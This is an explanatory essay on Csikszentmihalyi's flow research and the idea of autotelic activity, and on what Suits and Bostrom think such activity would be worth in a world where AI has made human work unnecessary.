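# Autotelic activity: Csikszentmihalyi's idea of doing things for their own sake, and its value if AI makes human effort unnecessary

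## What Csikszentmihalyi meant by autotelic activity, and what research on flow has found

An activity is autotelic when a person does it for its own sake and not for a further result. Chess is autotelic for someone who plays all Sunday because they like playing, but not for someone who plays only for the prize money. Progress in AI has made it less hypothetical to ask what would still be worth doing if machines did everything useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts autotelic activity among the possible answers in *Deep Utopia* (2024), but psychologists have studied the idea for longer and produced most of the evidence about it.

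The Hungarian-American psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi put autotelic activity at the centre of his theory of flow, his name for absorbed, enjoyable concentration on a task whose challenge matches the person's skill. The theory explains when an activity absorbs people. Whether such activity has value in itself and whether it can give a life meaning are two further questions, since a person can be completely absorbed in something worthless.

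### From *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* to *Flow*

Csikszentmihalyi published the first full statement of the theory in *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975). He wanted to know why some people spend years climbing or dancing for little reward, at a time when behaviourist psychologists explained what people do by the rewards that follow. He suspected that the reason was how the activity felt while it lasted. In *Flow* (1990), he recounts that his first studies drew on a few hundred people who seemed to spend their time on exactly what they preferred, among them artists, athletes, chess masters and surgeons. A climber who also wrote poetry told him that "the justification of climbing is climbing". The people he studied described much the same state, in which one action led to the next without deliberation, worries dropped away, and hours went by unnoticed.

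In the 1975 studies, Csikszentmihalyi also asked people to go without small routines such as doodling, whistling or joking with friends. Within hours they became irritable, and few could or would continue for more than a day. By 1990, when *Flow* summarised the research for general readers, he and colleagues abroad had interviewed thousands of people, including Navajo shepherds, farmers in the Italian Alps and assembly-line workers in Chicago. All of them gave very similar descriptions of flow.

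The word "autotelic" joins two Greek roots, *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal). Csikszentmihalyi contrasted it with "exotelic", his word for an activity done only for external reasons, such as pay. A person who plays the stock market to make money is not having an autotelic experience, but a person who plays it to prove their skill at predicting trends is, even if both end up with the same sum. A teacher whose aim is to produce good citizens is not having an autotelic experience, while one who teaches for the pleasure of being with children is. An observer could not tell the two teachers apart, but the first focuses on the consequences of teaching and the second on the activity itself.

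The stock-market example doesn't separate the two motives cleanly, because proving one's skill is also a result of a sort. Philosophers have since argued over what doing something "for its own sake" requires. The rough contrast was enough for Csikszentmihalyi's purposes, partly because he thought pure cases were rare. Most of what people do mixes the two motives, and the mixture changes over time. Surgeons usually begin their long training for exotelic reasons, such as helping people, earning well or winning respect. With luck they come to enjoy operating, and some told him they would do it even if they did not have to. A former colleague of his had hated the classical concerts his father dragged him to from the age of three. At about seven, during a Mozart overture, he suddenly heard how the music fitted together, and he loved classical music from then on. So an activity that someone starts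 out of duty or for pay can later become autotelic.

Csikszentmihalyi applied the word "autotelic" to activities, experiences and people, and one can be autotelic without the others. The standard examples of autotelic activities are games, sports, art and ritual, because people designed them largely to be enjoyable. An autotelic experience, which he also called flow, is the state of someone whose attention is on the activity itself. A professional footballer can play a match without having this experience, because he is bored or thinking about his contract. An autotelic personality is a disposition to find flow easily, even in circumstances that offer little help.

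His most striking examples of that disposition come from prisons. The Hungarian poet Tollas Tibor told him how inmates in solitary confinement under the communist regime organised a poetry-translation contest. They passed nominations from cell to cell for months before settling on Walt Whitman's "O Captain! My Captain!". Tollas had no paper, so he spread soap on the sole of his shoe, scratched his lines into it with a toothpick, memorised them, and started again. The contest occupied the prisoners for more than a year, and then they moved on to Schiller. They had almost nothing useful to do and set themselves a difficult task. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from the people who coped.

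### What flow requires

Csikszentmihalyi's respondents described both the conditions that produce flow and the experience itself. People in flow forget themselves and lose track of time. The conditions mostly concern the task and how the person sees it.

The person needs a clear goal and quick feedback on progress towards it. A tennis player knows she must return the ball, and knows at once whether she has. A climber wants to get up without falling, and can tell at every moment how he is doing. Painters and composers often start without a definite goal, so they need an internal standard good enough to judge each stroke or bar as it comes. The content of the feedback matters little. A ball landing between two white lines is of no use in itself, but the player values it because it shows she has succeeded.

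A trivial goal is not enough. Csikszentmihalyi remarks that he could aim to stay alive while sitting on his sofa and succeed for days, as the climber does, but without the climber's exhilaration. The challenge has to stretch the person's skill without overwhelming it, and the outcome has to be uncertain but open to the person's influence. In his account, people enjoy exercising control in a difficult situation, rather than already having control. Players can't influence a roulette wheel, but he says the gamblers who enjoy the game believe they can.

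A diagram in *Flow* shows how these conditions change as a person learns. The vertical axis measures challenge and the horizontal axis skill. A diagonal band, the flow channel, rises from the corner where both are low, with anxiety above it and boredom below. Csikszentmihalyi plots a boy called Alex, who is learning tennis, at four points:

- **A1.** Alex can barely play and is only trying to hit the ball over the net. That is about as much as he can manage, so he is probably in flow.
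- **A2.** After some practice his skill has grown but the task has not. Batting the ball over the net now bores him.
- **A3.** Alternatively, he meets a more practised opponent, sees how much harder tennis can be, and becomes anxious about how badly he plays.
- **A4.** He is back in the channel, higher up, with more skill and a harder task.

Alex can get from A2 to A4 by raising the challenge, for instance by trying to beat someone slightly better than he is, and from A3 to A4 by improving. In theory he could also retreat from A3 to A1, but Csikszentmihalyi thought it hard to ignore a challenge once one has noticed it. A4 is more complex than A1 because it requires more of the player, though it is no more enjoyable. It is also just as unstable, because Alex will go on improving or meeting better players. He will aim higher without being told to, because he wants to keep enjoying himself,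 and this is why Csikszentmihalyi held that flow leads to growth.

Both axes measure what the person perceives, meaning the challenges they are aware of and the skills they think they have. A beginner and a champion can therefore be equally absorbed, and the diagram doesn't show how a player ranks against others. Csikszentmihalyi said that objective conditions still have a strong influence, but they work through perception. For example, a mountain that one person wants to climb may not interest someone who wants to learn a piece of music.

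In the original model, flow could occur anywhere along the diagonal, including the bottom corner. But researchers later found that people didn't enjoy situations in which challenge and skill were both below what they were used to. The revised model therefore predicts flow only when the two are in balance and above the person's own average, and it labels the bottom corner apathy. Alex at A1 would be in flow only if getting the ball over the net is more challenging and takes more skill than what he usually does during the week.

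If flow depends on finding harder challenges, people can lose it when they run out of challenges. Csikszentmihalyi mentions Paul Morphy, the nineteenth-century American chess master, who at 22 travelled to Europe and beat everyone who dared to play him. When he returned to New York, potential opponents refused to play him even at favourable odds, and he became a paranoid recluse. Csikszentmihalyi blamed the loss of Morphy's only source of flow, though he allowed that the explanation might instead be that chess attracts fragile people.

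He also describes a whole community that deliberately addressed the same problem. The Shushwap people of British Columbia (usually spelled Shuswap) lived in a region rich in salmon, game and edible roots. According to the account he quotes, their elders held that life at times became too predictable, and that without challenge it had no meaning. So every 25 to 30 years the entire village moved to another part of its territory, where people had to learn new streams and game trails. The story fits the theory almost too well, and Csikszentmihalyi had it second-hand, from a 1986 letter in which the Canadian ethnographer Richard Kool reported what elders said. Kool also wrote that moving let the exploited land recover, which would be reason enough to move.

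### Testing the theory

Interviews with enthusiasts could not show how often ordinary people are in flow, so Csikszentmihalyi's group developed experience sampling, a method that signals people at random times of day to record what they are doing and how they feel. *Optimal experience in work and leisure* (Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre, 1989) used this method to follow 78 adult workers for a week. Whether people were in flow affected the quality of their experience more than whether they were at work or at leisure, on every measure except relaxation and motivation. Surprisingly, the great majority of flow reports came from work.

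*Flow* gives a fuller breakdown, based on more than 4,800 reports from over a hundred full-time workers. Csikszentmihalyi counted a person as in flow whenever they rated both challenge and skill above their own average for the week. People were in flow in 54% of the reports they made while actually working and 18% of those they made during leisure. They were apathetic in 16% of the work reports and 52% of the leisure reports. Managers were in flow at work more often than blue-collar workers (64% against 47%), but even assembly-line workers were in flow more than twice as often at work as in leisure. Yet people were much more likely to wish they were doing something else when at work than when at leisure, whether or not they were in flow.

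Researchers call this the paradox of work. Csikszentmihalyi's explanation was that jobs have built-in goals, feedback and challenges, while people have to structure their free time themselves. He also thought people misjudge their jobs because their culture has taught them to see work as an imposition. He rejected the simpler explanation, that people need to recover from hard work, on the weak evidence of a single Alpine village, where some farmers work longer hours than Americans and then fill their evenings with demanding pastimes.

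Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, criticized the 1989 study for inferring flow from high challenge and high skill instead of measuring it directly. Jobs demand more of both than most leisure does, so work was bound to score well. They gave 100 German employees a ten-item questionnaire on flow itself at seven random moments a day for a week, and collected 4,504 complete reports. They also separated active leisure (sport, gardening, music, time with friends) from passive leisure (television, resting, coffee breaks). The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

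| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Stress and worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Active leisure | 5.20 | 5.45 | 2.45 |
| Passive leisure | 4.33 | 5.24 | 2.34 |
| Chores and obligations | 4.71 | 4.97 | 2.91 |

Work still scored higher for flow than active leisure, but only slightly. Creative pastimes such as painting and making music had the highest flow score of any activity, 5.72, though this rests on only 87 reports. Most of the gap found earlier between work and leisure seems to be a difference between doing something and watching television. People were also happier and less stressed in both kinds of leisure than at work, which makes their preference for leisure less paradoxical. Engeser and Baumann also asked people whether something important was at stake in what they were doing, and the answers partly explained why experience at work and at leisure differed. This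 result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that leisure could replace work.

None of this shows that matching challenge to skill causes flow, since people might take on harder tasks because they already feel absorbed and capable. In *Flow and regulatory compatibility*, Keller and Bless (2008) tested this in two experiments with a computer game similar to Tetris, varying how well its demands fitted the player's skill. A good fit did produce more of the experience of flow, most strongly among people with a habitual "action orientation", roughly a tendency to get on with things. In any experiment of this type, a game that is far too easy or far too hard may make people stop trying, in which case the comparison partly measures effort. Even so, the results support the theory's claim that the match leads to flow. A 2015 meta-analysis by Fong and colleagues also supported the balance of challenge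 and skill as a condition of flow, together with clear goals and a sense of control.

Results vary somewhat with who takes part. Asakawa (2004), in *Flow Experience and Autotelic Personality in Japanese College Students*, collected 4,197 reports from 102 students and found that their experience was best when challenge and skill were both high, as the theory predicts. Moneta (2004), in *The Flow Model of Intrinsic Motivation in Chinese*, found that Chinese students departed from the American pattern. The paper examined possible reasons, including culture and whether people see themselves as independent of others or bound up with them. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing discrepancies between actual and ideal affect across adulthood*, asked 393 Americans aged 17 to 79 how they felt during various activities and how they would ideally like to feel. Actual and ideal feelings were closer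 when skill matched challenge, for both calm and excited pleasant feelings. This study is useful because it compares people's moods with their own ideals and does not assume that everyone wants to be stimulated.

Asakawa also pointed out that estimates of how common flow is depend heavily on the scoring rule. If researchers compare each person only with that person's own average, nearly everyone will record some flow in a week, however dull the week. When asked directly in surveys, over a third of respondents in the United States and Germany said they rarely or never experienced it. Csikszentmihalyi conceded that under a much stricter test, perhaps fewer than 1% of his reports would qualify. The 54% figure is therefore poor evidence of how common deep absorption is, though it is good evidence of where people feel relatively stretched.

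To study the autotelic personality, Asakawa compared the 26 students who spent the most time in flow with the 26 who spent the least. The high-flow students tended to be in situations where the challenge slightly exceeded their skill, while the low-flow students tended to be in situations where their skill exceeded the challenge. This fits the idea that some people seek out difficulty. But Asakawa grouped the students by their time in flow, so the comparison cannot show that a stable trait produces flow.

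Nearly all these findings rest on self-report, which is a reasonable way to learn whether people feel absorbed. Asking people on the spot avoids the distortions of memory, but a person in flow is not supposed to be thinking about themselves, and the signal to report makes them do so. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre proposed that workers' wish to be elsewhere merely repeats a cultural stereotype. Engeser and Baumann were reluctant to accept this explanation because workers' reports of feeling strong and creative might then repeat a stereotype too. Even an accurate report of absorption doesn't show whether the activity was worth being absorbed in.

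### Csikszentmihalyi's warnings

Csikszentmihalyi thought that almost any enjoyable activity can become addictive, meaning that it stops being a choice and crowds out the rest of life. Surgeons told him that operating was "like taking heroin". Early ethnographers described Plains Indians who gambled away their weapons, horses and clothes and walked home naked in winter. The clear goals and quick feedback that make a game absorbing are part of the danger, because a person used to them may lose the patience to deal with anything less orderly.

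Flow also doesn't depend on the goal being a decent one. Some Vietnam veterans remembered front-line combat with nostalgia and found it more exhilarating than anything in civilian life, because the aim was obvious, the feedback was immediate, and nothing else intruded. Burglars said they would give up breaking into houses if someone showed them anything legal that was as much fun. Robert Oppenheimer called his work on the atomic bomb a "sweet problem". Csikszentmihalyi extended the point to whole societies. He thought the Nazi and fascist regimes attracted many Europeans partly because they offered simple goals and renewed involvement after years of confusion, and he observed that Athenian citizens owed their graceful lives to the slaves who worked their property.

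Csikszentmihalyi concluded that flow is "not 'good' in an absolute sense". He valued it because it can make life richer and the self stronger and more complex. He thought that whether a particular instance does good in any larger sense should be judged by wider social criteria, which the psychology of flow does not supply.

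## Suits and later philosophers on playing games when nothing needs doing

Psychologists study what absorbs people who also have jobs, chores and bills. Philosophers have long asked what would be worth doing if people had none of these. Karl Marx thought people who had overcome scarcity would keep working because they would want to produce things for the sake of producing them. Bernard Suits (1925–2007), who taught philosophy at the University of Waterloo in Canada, thought they would play games. His book *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978) is a dialogue in which Aesop's grasshopper, who plays all summer and dies in the winter, defends his way of life against that of the ants.

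### What counts as playing a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein used games as his main example of things that have no common definition, only overlapping resemblances. Suits disagreed and offered a four-part definition. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka shows how golf fits it.

A player needs a goal that anyone could describe and reach without the game, which Suits called the prelusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for play). In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole in the ground. The player uses only the means that the rules permit, so a golfer hits the ball with clubs and plays it from where it lies. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball down the fairway and dropping it in. The player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible, and Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude. A farmer who harvests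 by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses inefficient means, but he isn't playing a game, because he would rather have the machine. Suits summarised playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The definition doesn't match ordinary usage exactly. It counts mountain climbing as a game and leaves out Ring Around the Rosie, which follows a script. Hurka replies that a few mismatches don't matter if the definition picks out something unified and interesting. Such a definition is enough for asking what people would do if they had no needs.

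A game doesn't have to be autotelic for the person playing it. A professional golfer who plays only for the money still accepts the rules in order to play golf, and so is playing a game. Suits reserved the word "play" for what people do for its own sake. In his utopia nobody needs money, so there are no professionals, and everyone who joins a game is also playing in this narrower sense.

### The argument from a world without need

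Suits imagined a world in which machines that people control by telepathy do everything now called work. Christopher Yorke's *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (2019) collects the passages in which Suits describes this world.

1. Machines supply every material good on demand. People have also solved their psychological and social problems, and they know everything there is to know.
2. Nobody has to do anything as a means to something else, so people do only what they value for itself.
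3. Most of the activities that people now value for themselves have nothing left to work on. There are no wrongs to prevent and no truths to discover. Art draws on hopes, fears and conflicts that no longer arise, and love and friendship survive only in weakened forms.
4. People with nothing to strive for would be bored, and a life worth living needs some effort.
5. They therefore need an activity that involves real striving towards a goal but isn't itself a means to anything further.
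6. Games are exactly this, because players accept obstacles in order to have the activity of overcoming them.
7. So game-playing is what remains, and Suits called it the "ideal of existence".

His examples are two bored utopians. John Striver could have a house by thinking of one, but he builds it himself because carpentry takes skill. William Seeker works out scientific answers that are already available to him. Both reject the more efficient method so that they can do the activity, so both are playing games. Suits then restores much of what step 3 removed. Players can admire one another and become friends, artists can portray victory and defeat, and morality may return as sportsmanship.

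Step 3 is still the weakest. Listening to a symphony is valuable in itself without being a game, and it is hard to see why abundance would spoil it. Archer and Wildman, in *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia*, argue that some games essentially involve engaging with artworks, so people who played them would not have given up art. Step 4, the claim that people need effort, is partly empirical, and the evidence is mixed. Csikszentmihalyi's workers were often apathetic in their free time, but Engeser and Baumann's were happier at leisure than at work. Steffen Borge says the claim that people in Suits's utopia would inevitably play games is obviously false, but he finds the claim that they might defensible. The argument supports about that much. Games could supply effort where nothing requires it, but other activities needn't disappear.

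Suits raises a doubt of his own late in the book, when the utopians begin to think that if their lives are merely games, they are scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers, and eventually they outlaw computer-built houses. In time everyone forgets that carpentry and science were games and takes them for vital work. Liam Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, reads the story more as a comment on how societies value work and play now than as a forecast.

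On a more literal reading, Suits's utopians must either deceive themselves or accept that their lives amount to nothing. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) summarises research by Deborah Vossen, who looks for an alternative in the experience of "being-in-the-zone", which sounds much like flow. Absorption would cure boredom, but the utopians are troubled because what they do seems pointless, and a person can find an activity absorbing and still think it pointless.

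### Whether anyone can say what utopian games would be

Suits urged his readers to start designing utopian games at once, in case abundance arrived and left everyone with nothing to do. Yorke bases an objection on this advice. He calls activities like Striver's carpentry games-by-default, chores that become games only because nobody has to do them. If these prevented boredom, there would be no urgent need to design games. Yorke argues that Suits must therefore also have been relying on games-by-design, which people create as games, but Suits never described one that would suit his utopians.

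Yorke tries to work out what such games could be from the rest of Suits's description. Nobody in utopia can come to harm, which excludes boxing and Russian roulette. Nobody behaves badly, which excludes Diplomacy and Werewolf, where players have to lie. The games can't be boring either. That excludes tic-tac-toe, which has a known solution, and Snakes and Ladders, which is pure chance. It even excludes chess, because utopians would have endless time to study it. Since almost no familiar games are left, Yorke concludes that utopian games are "unknown and unknowable", and that we therefore have no good reason to believe that playing them is the best life. He adds that people without practical needs would be so unlike us that we couldn't understand what they valued.

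John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), sets out this objection but thinks that Yorke excludes too much. Doctors in a technologically perfect world could presumably repair a boxer's injuries. Deceiving an opponent in Diplomacy isn't lying, because lying requires a setting where people are supposed to tell the truth. Players can stay occupied with a game until they solve it, then start another. Danaher had always taken Suits's games to be mostly today's practical activities, done for fun, which leaves little mystery about them.

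Danaher also doubts that Suits's argument requires a world with no practical needs. Machines would only have to take over the work of supplying food, shelter and goods, and the very rich already live in something close to that condition. But Danaher worries that people keep turning wants into needs. Those who no longer had to work for food might pursue status just as urgently, and then the world without need would never quite arrive. Even so, he thinks one could salvage the basic idea that people would be better off playing games than securing their material well-being.

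Rust (2024), in *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*, answers Yorke with an idea from Suits's own book. Suits described "open games", in which players try to keep the game going rather than win, as in a table-tennis rally or a game of cops and robbers. Rust argues that utopian games are intelligible after all, because people already play open games, and that these games could keep even immortal people interested.

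Yorke also offers a more sympathetic reading in *Bernard Suits on Capacities* (2018). Some human abilities, such as the one behind skill at checkmate, have no use outside a game. People now use other abilities to meet practical demands, and those abilities would go unused if the demands disappeared. On this reading, Suits wanted people to design games that would bring out as many of these abilities as possible, and they could begin without knowing what utopia would be like.

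Together, these replies are a fairly good answer to the charge of unintelligibility. Carpentry, chess and table-tennis rallies are easy to imagine in a world of abundance. It is less clear whether they would be worth spending a lifetime on, which depends on what is good about playing them.

### Difficulty, achievement and the struggle to win

Hurka thinks that difficult activities are good in themselves and that good games are difficult by design. Rock, paper, scissors has a goal and a rule against the easy way of reaching it, waiting to see the opponent's throw. But it isn't hard, so there is little value in playing it.

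Hurka uses a simple model to show how complexity adds value. Each goal a person achieves, other than by luck, counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected achievements are worth seven units. Suppose instead that four of the goals are means to two others, two for each, and that those two are means to a seventh. The four at the bottom still count for one each, the two in the middle for three each, and the one at the top for seven, for a total of 17. Hurka admits that the numbers are artificial, but they illustrate how a round of golf could have value even though a ball being in a hole has none. Someone who loves the game because it is difficult adds a further good, since on Hurka's view it is good to love a good thing for what makes it good.

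Hurka still rejects Suits's claim that playing games is the ideal of existence. He holds that success in a game is worth less than equally difficult success that also produces something good, so people should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. Someone in utopia could follow every procedure that a doctor follows today, but if pressing a button would cure the patient anyway, following the procedures would lack the value of actually curing someone. Suits's utopia would lose this good because it is perfect, though Hurka allows that it might still be the better world on balance.

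Hurka also considers a problem like the one behind Csikszentmihalyi's warnings about flow in war and crime. If difficulty is always good, a genocide is in one respect better for being hard to carry out. Hurka says that anyone who can't accept this can hold that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral, and the aims of games are at least neutral. In the other half of the exchange, John Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play rather than achievement, while *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both.

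On Hurka's model, if two people play equally well and one fails through bad luck, the other's play was worth more. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency*, describes players who care much less about the result. In what he calls striving play, people take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. In achievement play, they want to win for the sake of winning or for what it brings, such as money.

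Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. He might sensibly refuse a professional's offer of free lessons for him alone, because he would start beating her and the games would stop being fun. While they are playing, however, he has to try wholeheartedly to win. Some party games make sense only if players try to win but are really playing for fun. In Bag On Your Head, players with paper bags over their heads stumble around trying to pull the bags off one another. The last player left has won without realising it, and the best part is watching how long they take to find out, which is funny only because they were really trying.

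This bears on Suits's worry about self-deception. If people can throw themselves into an arbitrary goal for an hour and then drop it, they can enjoy building a house by hand without pretending that anyone needs it. This is easier for an evening than for a lifetime, though, and Nguyen's examples last only an evening. Striving play also needn't be autotelic. A person may run marathons only to stay healthy, and would lose that reason if machines kept everyone fit. The remaining reason would be wanting the struggle for its own sake, and philosophers disagree about what that means.

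### What "for its own sake" means

Stephen Schmid argued in papers from 2009 and 2011 that the idea of autotelic activity is too unclear to define play. He found that philosophers applied the word to activities people do for intrinsic reasons such as fun, activities they value in themselves, and activities that are ends in themselves. He could find no property that would make an action an end in itself, and he thought philosophers must mean that people act for reasons such as fun or pleasure. But if someone plays because it is fun, then fun seems to be a further purpose. Robert Reimer quotes Schmid's argument and replies to it in *Play as an Autotelic Activity* (2024).

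Reimer answers that "an end in itself" describes the activity's place in a person's reasons, so there is no special property of the activity to look for. If you ask people why they are doing it, they soon have no reason left to give except that they like doing it.

Games nevertheless involve means and ends, since a pitcher throws the ball to strike out the batter. Reimer accounts for this with a term from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who in 1966 called an activity "orthotelic" if its steps are means to a goal inside it but the activity as a whole is an end in itself. Reimer's example is baking a cake because you enjoy baking. Each step, such as breaking the eggs to make the batter, serves the goal of having a baked cake. The baking as a whole serves no further goal, even if you eat the cake afterwards or feed it to the dog.

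Someone who bakes only because they need a cake for a birthday party would gladly skip the work, but someone who bakes for its own sake wouldn't. They wouldn't drag out the mixing either, because they want to do the whole process properly, and the process aims at a finished cake.

In a game, victory takes the place of the cake. The player makes every move in order to win, but doesn't play in order to have won. A player who loses may be disappointed and still have done what they came to do, whereas someone who played only for the prize money and lost has failed. Reimer and Hurka can both be right, since Reimer describes what the player wants and Hurka asks how much the performance is worth.

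Reimer answers the point about fun by separating two kinds of pleasure. People who take the drug MDMA for the euphoria would gladly have the euphoria without the pill. Following the philosopher Candace Vogler, Reimer describes the pleasure of a basketball game as absorption in the game, not a separate product of it. This absorption comes only to someone who is trying to win rather than trying to feel pleasure. Fun of this kind isn't a further purpose, so it gives Schmid no reason to drop the idea of an end in itself.

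The account is less convincing about mixed motives, which Csikszentmihalyi thought were the normal case. Reimer holds that a goal outside the activity makes the whole activity instrumental. By that standard, a keen baker who also needs a cake for Saturday isn't baking for its own sake, even if she would have baked one anyway. Hurka requires only that people play at least partly for the sake of the game, which fits the baker better.

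Reimer's account concerns a person's reasons for doing an activity, while Csikszentmihalyi's concerns where their attention goes, so an activity can fit one account and not the other. Csikszentmihalyi's bored footballer was a professional, but an amateur who plays only because he likes football can be just as bored. He plays for its own sake in Reimer's sense but isn't having an autotelic experience. Conversely, someone who works for the pay might become absorbed in the work. Reimer seems to rule this out, because he holds that absorption requires a person to aim solely at the activity. Yet the employees Engeser and Baumann studied, most of whom presumably needed their wages, reported about as much flow at work as in active leisure.

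In a world without need, people would have no goals outside the activity itself. Anything they still chose to do would be for its own sake in Reimer's sense, but they might find it dull.

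## How Bostrom uses autotelic activity in Deep Utopia

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. He goes further than Suits by imagining machines that could remake people themselves as well as supply whatever they ask for. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that superintelligent AI arrives safely and that people use it well, and he asks what they would then have to live for. The book takes the form of lectures that a fictional, older Bostrom gives over a week, and it explores several answers without settling on one. Bostrom is often plainer in interviews, particularly *The path to utopia* (2024), with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg.

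### From losing jobs to losing the point of leisure

Bostrom begins with what he calls shallow redundancy, a problem he considers fairly superficial. If machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, nobody will pay people to work, and those who found purpose in their jobs will lose that purpose.

Bostrom expects little demand for human labour once AI is better at nearly everything, except in jobs where customers specifically want a human being. In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians. Earlier gains in productivity didn't abolish work. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that by about now people would scarcely need to work, but Bostrom reckons that they work perhaps a quarter less than they did then, because they took most of the gains as extra consumption. Much of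 that consumption is competitive, and growth can't satisfy competitive wants, since two billionaires can't both own the world's biggest yacht. But wanting more money keeps people in work only if someone will pay them, which Bostrom expects to be rare once AI can do most jobs better.

Bostrom's answer to shallow redundancy is a culture of leisure, which would value enjoyment and appreciation above usefulness. In *AI and the meaning of life*, Anthony Cuthbertson reports that this would mean replacing the whole school curriculum. People would learn to get more out of art, sport, nature, food and conversation. In a review titled *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) finds the proposal persuasive and notes that Bostrom supports it with historical precedents. According to a passage that Daniel Smith quotes, even a life of brawling, overeating and sleeping late could be much better than one of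 deprivation or drudgery.

A culture of leisure works only if leisure has a point, and Bostrom thinks much of it would lose its point too. Many people exercise to get fit, but if tiny robots could condition the body during sleep, an hour on a treadmill would add nothing to anyone's health. People study a language to speak it, but if an AI could edit the brain to add the language, they could skip the years of study. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. Calum Chace, who also reviewed the book, lists shopping, gardening and collecting antiques among the pastimes at risk. Even parenting might be at risk. Bostrom writes that if an AI could build a perfect substitute parent, people who insisted on raising a child themselves might be doing the child slight harm.

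Learning would probably still take human effort for a long time. As Bostrom explained to Bi, a machine that installed a skill would have to read the brain's existing connections, perhaps trillions of them, and work out what they encode. It would then have to work out which connections to change, and physically change them, without damaging what was already there or altering the person's character too much. He thinks this would take a mature superintelligence. Until then, people who want to make detailed changes to their own minds will have to read, think and talk.

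Neither technology would stop anyone from exercising or studying. People who run because they like running would still have their reason to run, but those who run to get fit would lose theirs. The examples suggest that people do more of their leisure activities for the results than they notice.

In what Bostrom calls the post-instrumental condition, technology has removed the practical need for effort in nearly every part of life. Everyone who has ever lived has had things they needed to do, such as earning the rent or brushing their teeth. Bostrom compares the structure these needs give people's lives to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He asks whether anything else could provide that structure, or whether people would turn into contented "pleasure blobs".

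### Pleasure and richness of experience

Bostrom sets up what he calls "five rings of defence" against this prospect: pleasure, richness of experience, autotelic activity, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement. A good life in utopia could include all of them. He introduces each by asking what a life with only the earlier ones would still lack.

Bostrom starts with pleasure because technology could supply it directly and in enormous amounts. He told Greenberg that people too easily dismiss a life of pleasure as one for blissed-out junkies, and that pleasure might be the most important good. He also thinks ending present suffering might be reason enough to want utopia, but he sets that aside to ask what good things could exist there.

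A person could, however, feel blissful about nothing. What Bostrom calls "experience texture", or richness of experience, gives the pleasure an object. People would enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness. He points out that in some traditional ideas of heaven, the blessed likewise feel love and happiness from contemplating God. Technology could also improve people's ability to appreciate things, so that someone who now finds quantum physics impenetrable might come to find it beautiful.

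Bostrom is unsure whether people with very long lives would run out of great art and deep truths to appreciate, but he argues that some pleasures don't wear out. In his example, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a reader might exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but the 162,330th cup of tea, on that reader's 200th birthday, may be as good as one from a century earlier.

### Why act if pleasure is free?

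Bostrom uses autotelic activity to answer the worry that utopians would be passive. Someone who spends centuries looking at beautiful things and drinking tea may be very happy, but they aren't doing much. *New Book Summary*, from the website ToSummarise, gives games, art and relationships as examples of autotelic activities, which people could pursue for their own sake even if nobody needed the results.

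Today, a person who plays tennis for fun has to play to get the enjoyment. In Bostrom's utopia, technology could deliver enjoyment directly, just as it could deliver fitness. Tennis played only for the pleasant feeling would then lose its point, as would running on a treadmill for fitness, so "because it's fun" can't fully explain why people would still play.

Bostrom replies that pleasure may not be the only thing worth having. He asked Greenberg why people who think some activities are intrinsically valuable couldn't do those too. They wouldn't have to give up any pleasure, because technology could make them enjoy whatever they were doing. He pictures people contemplating beauty and playing games, and greatly enjoying both. On this view, playing is a second good alongside the pleasure rather than a means to it, and a life with both is better than a life of pleasure alone.

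Bostrom's reply depends on the assumption that something besides pleasure matters. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters has no reason to get up and play, and Bostrom doesn't try to refute them. Instead, he compares people who play games and appreciate beauty with a junkie sprawled in bliss on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room. Most readers will prefer the first life, but the squalor of the second makes the choice too easy. A better test of whether activity adds anything would compare the player with someone equally happy who sits in a garden and admires the view. Many people would probably still choose to play, but the choice would be less clear.

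Hurka's view that difficult activities are good in themselves would support Bostrom's premise, as would any other account on which doing something well has value apart from how it feels. Reimer's account of fun suggests another reply. If the fun of basketball is absorption in the game, a machine can't supply that fun without the game. It might supply a perfect illusion of playing, but then the question would be whether it matters that the person isn't really doing anything.

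Bostrom can't appeal to boredom as Suits does, because his utopians could alter their brains so that nothing bored them. He illustrates the point, as Chace recounts, with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer has rewired himself to exult in carving perfect chair legs, and he is still delighted after hundreds of thousands of them. His life is boring even though he never feels bored. His carving seems as autotelic as an activity can be, since he wants nothing from it except to do it. So if Peer's life is missing something, doing activities for their own sake isn't enough to make them valuable, and they must also be worth doing.

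Bostrom's use of the word "autotelic" doesn't show that he took the idea from Csikszentmihalyi. He explained this part of his answer to Greenberg without mentioning Csikszentmihalyi or flow, and it doesn't rely on any finding about flow. Csikszentmihalyi wanted to know when people become absorbed, whereas Bostrom needs some activity to be good whether or not it absorbs anyone. Smith makes the two ideas sound closer than they are by explaining the term in Bostrom's book as meaning that an activity is stimulating in its own right, useful or not.

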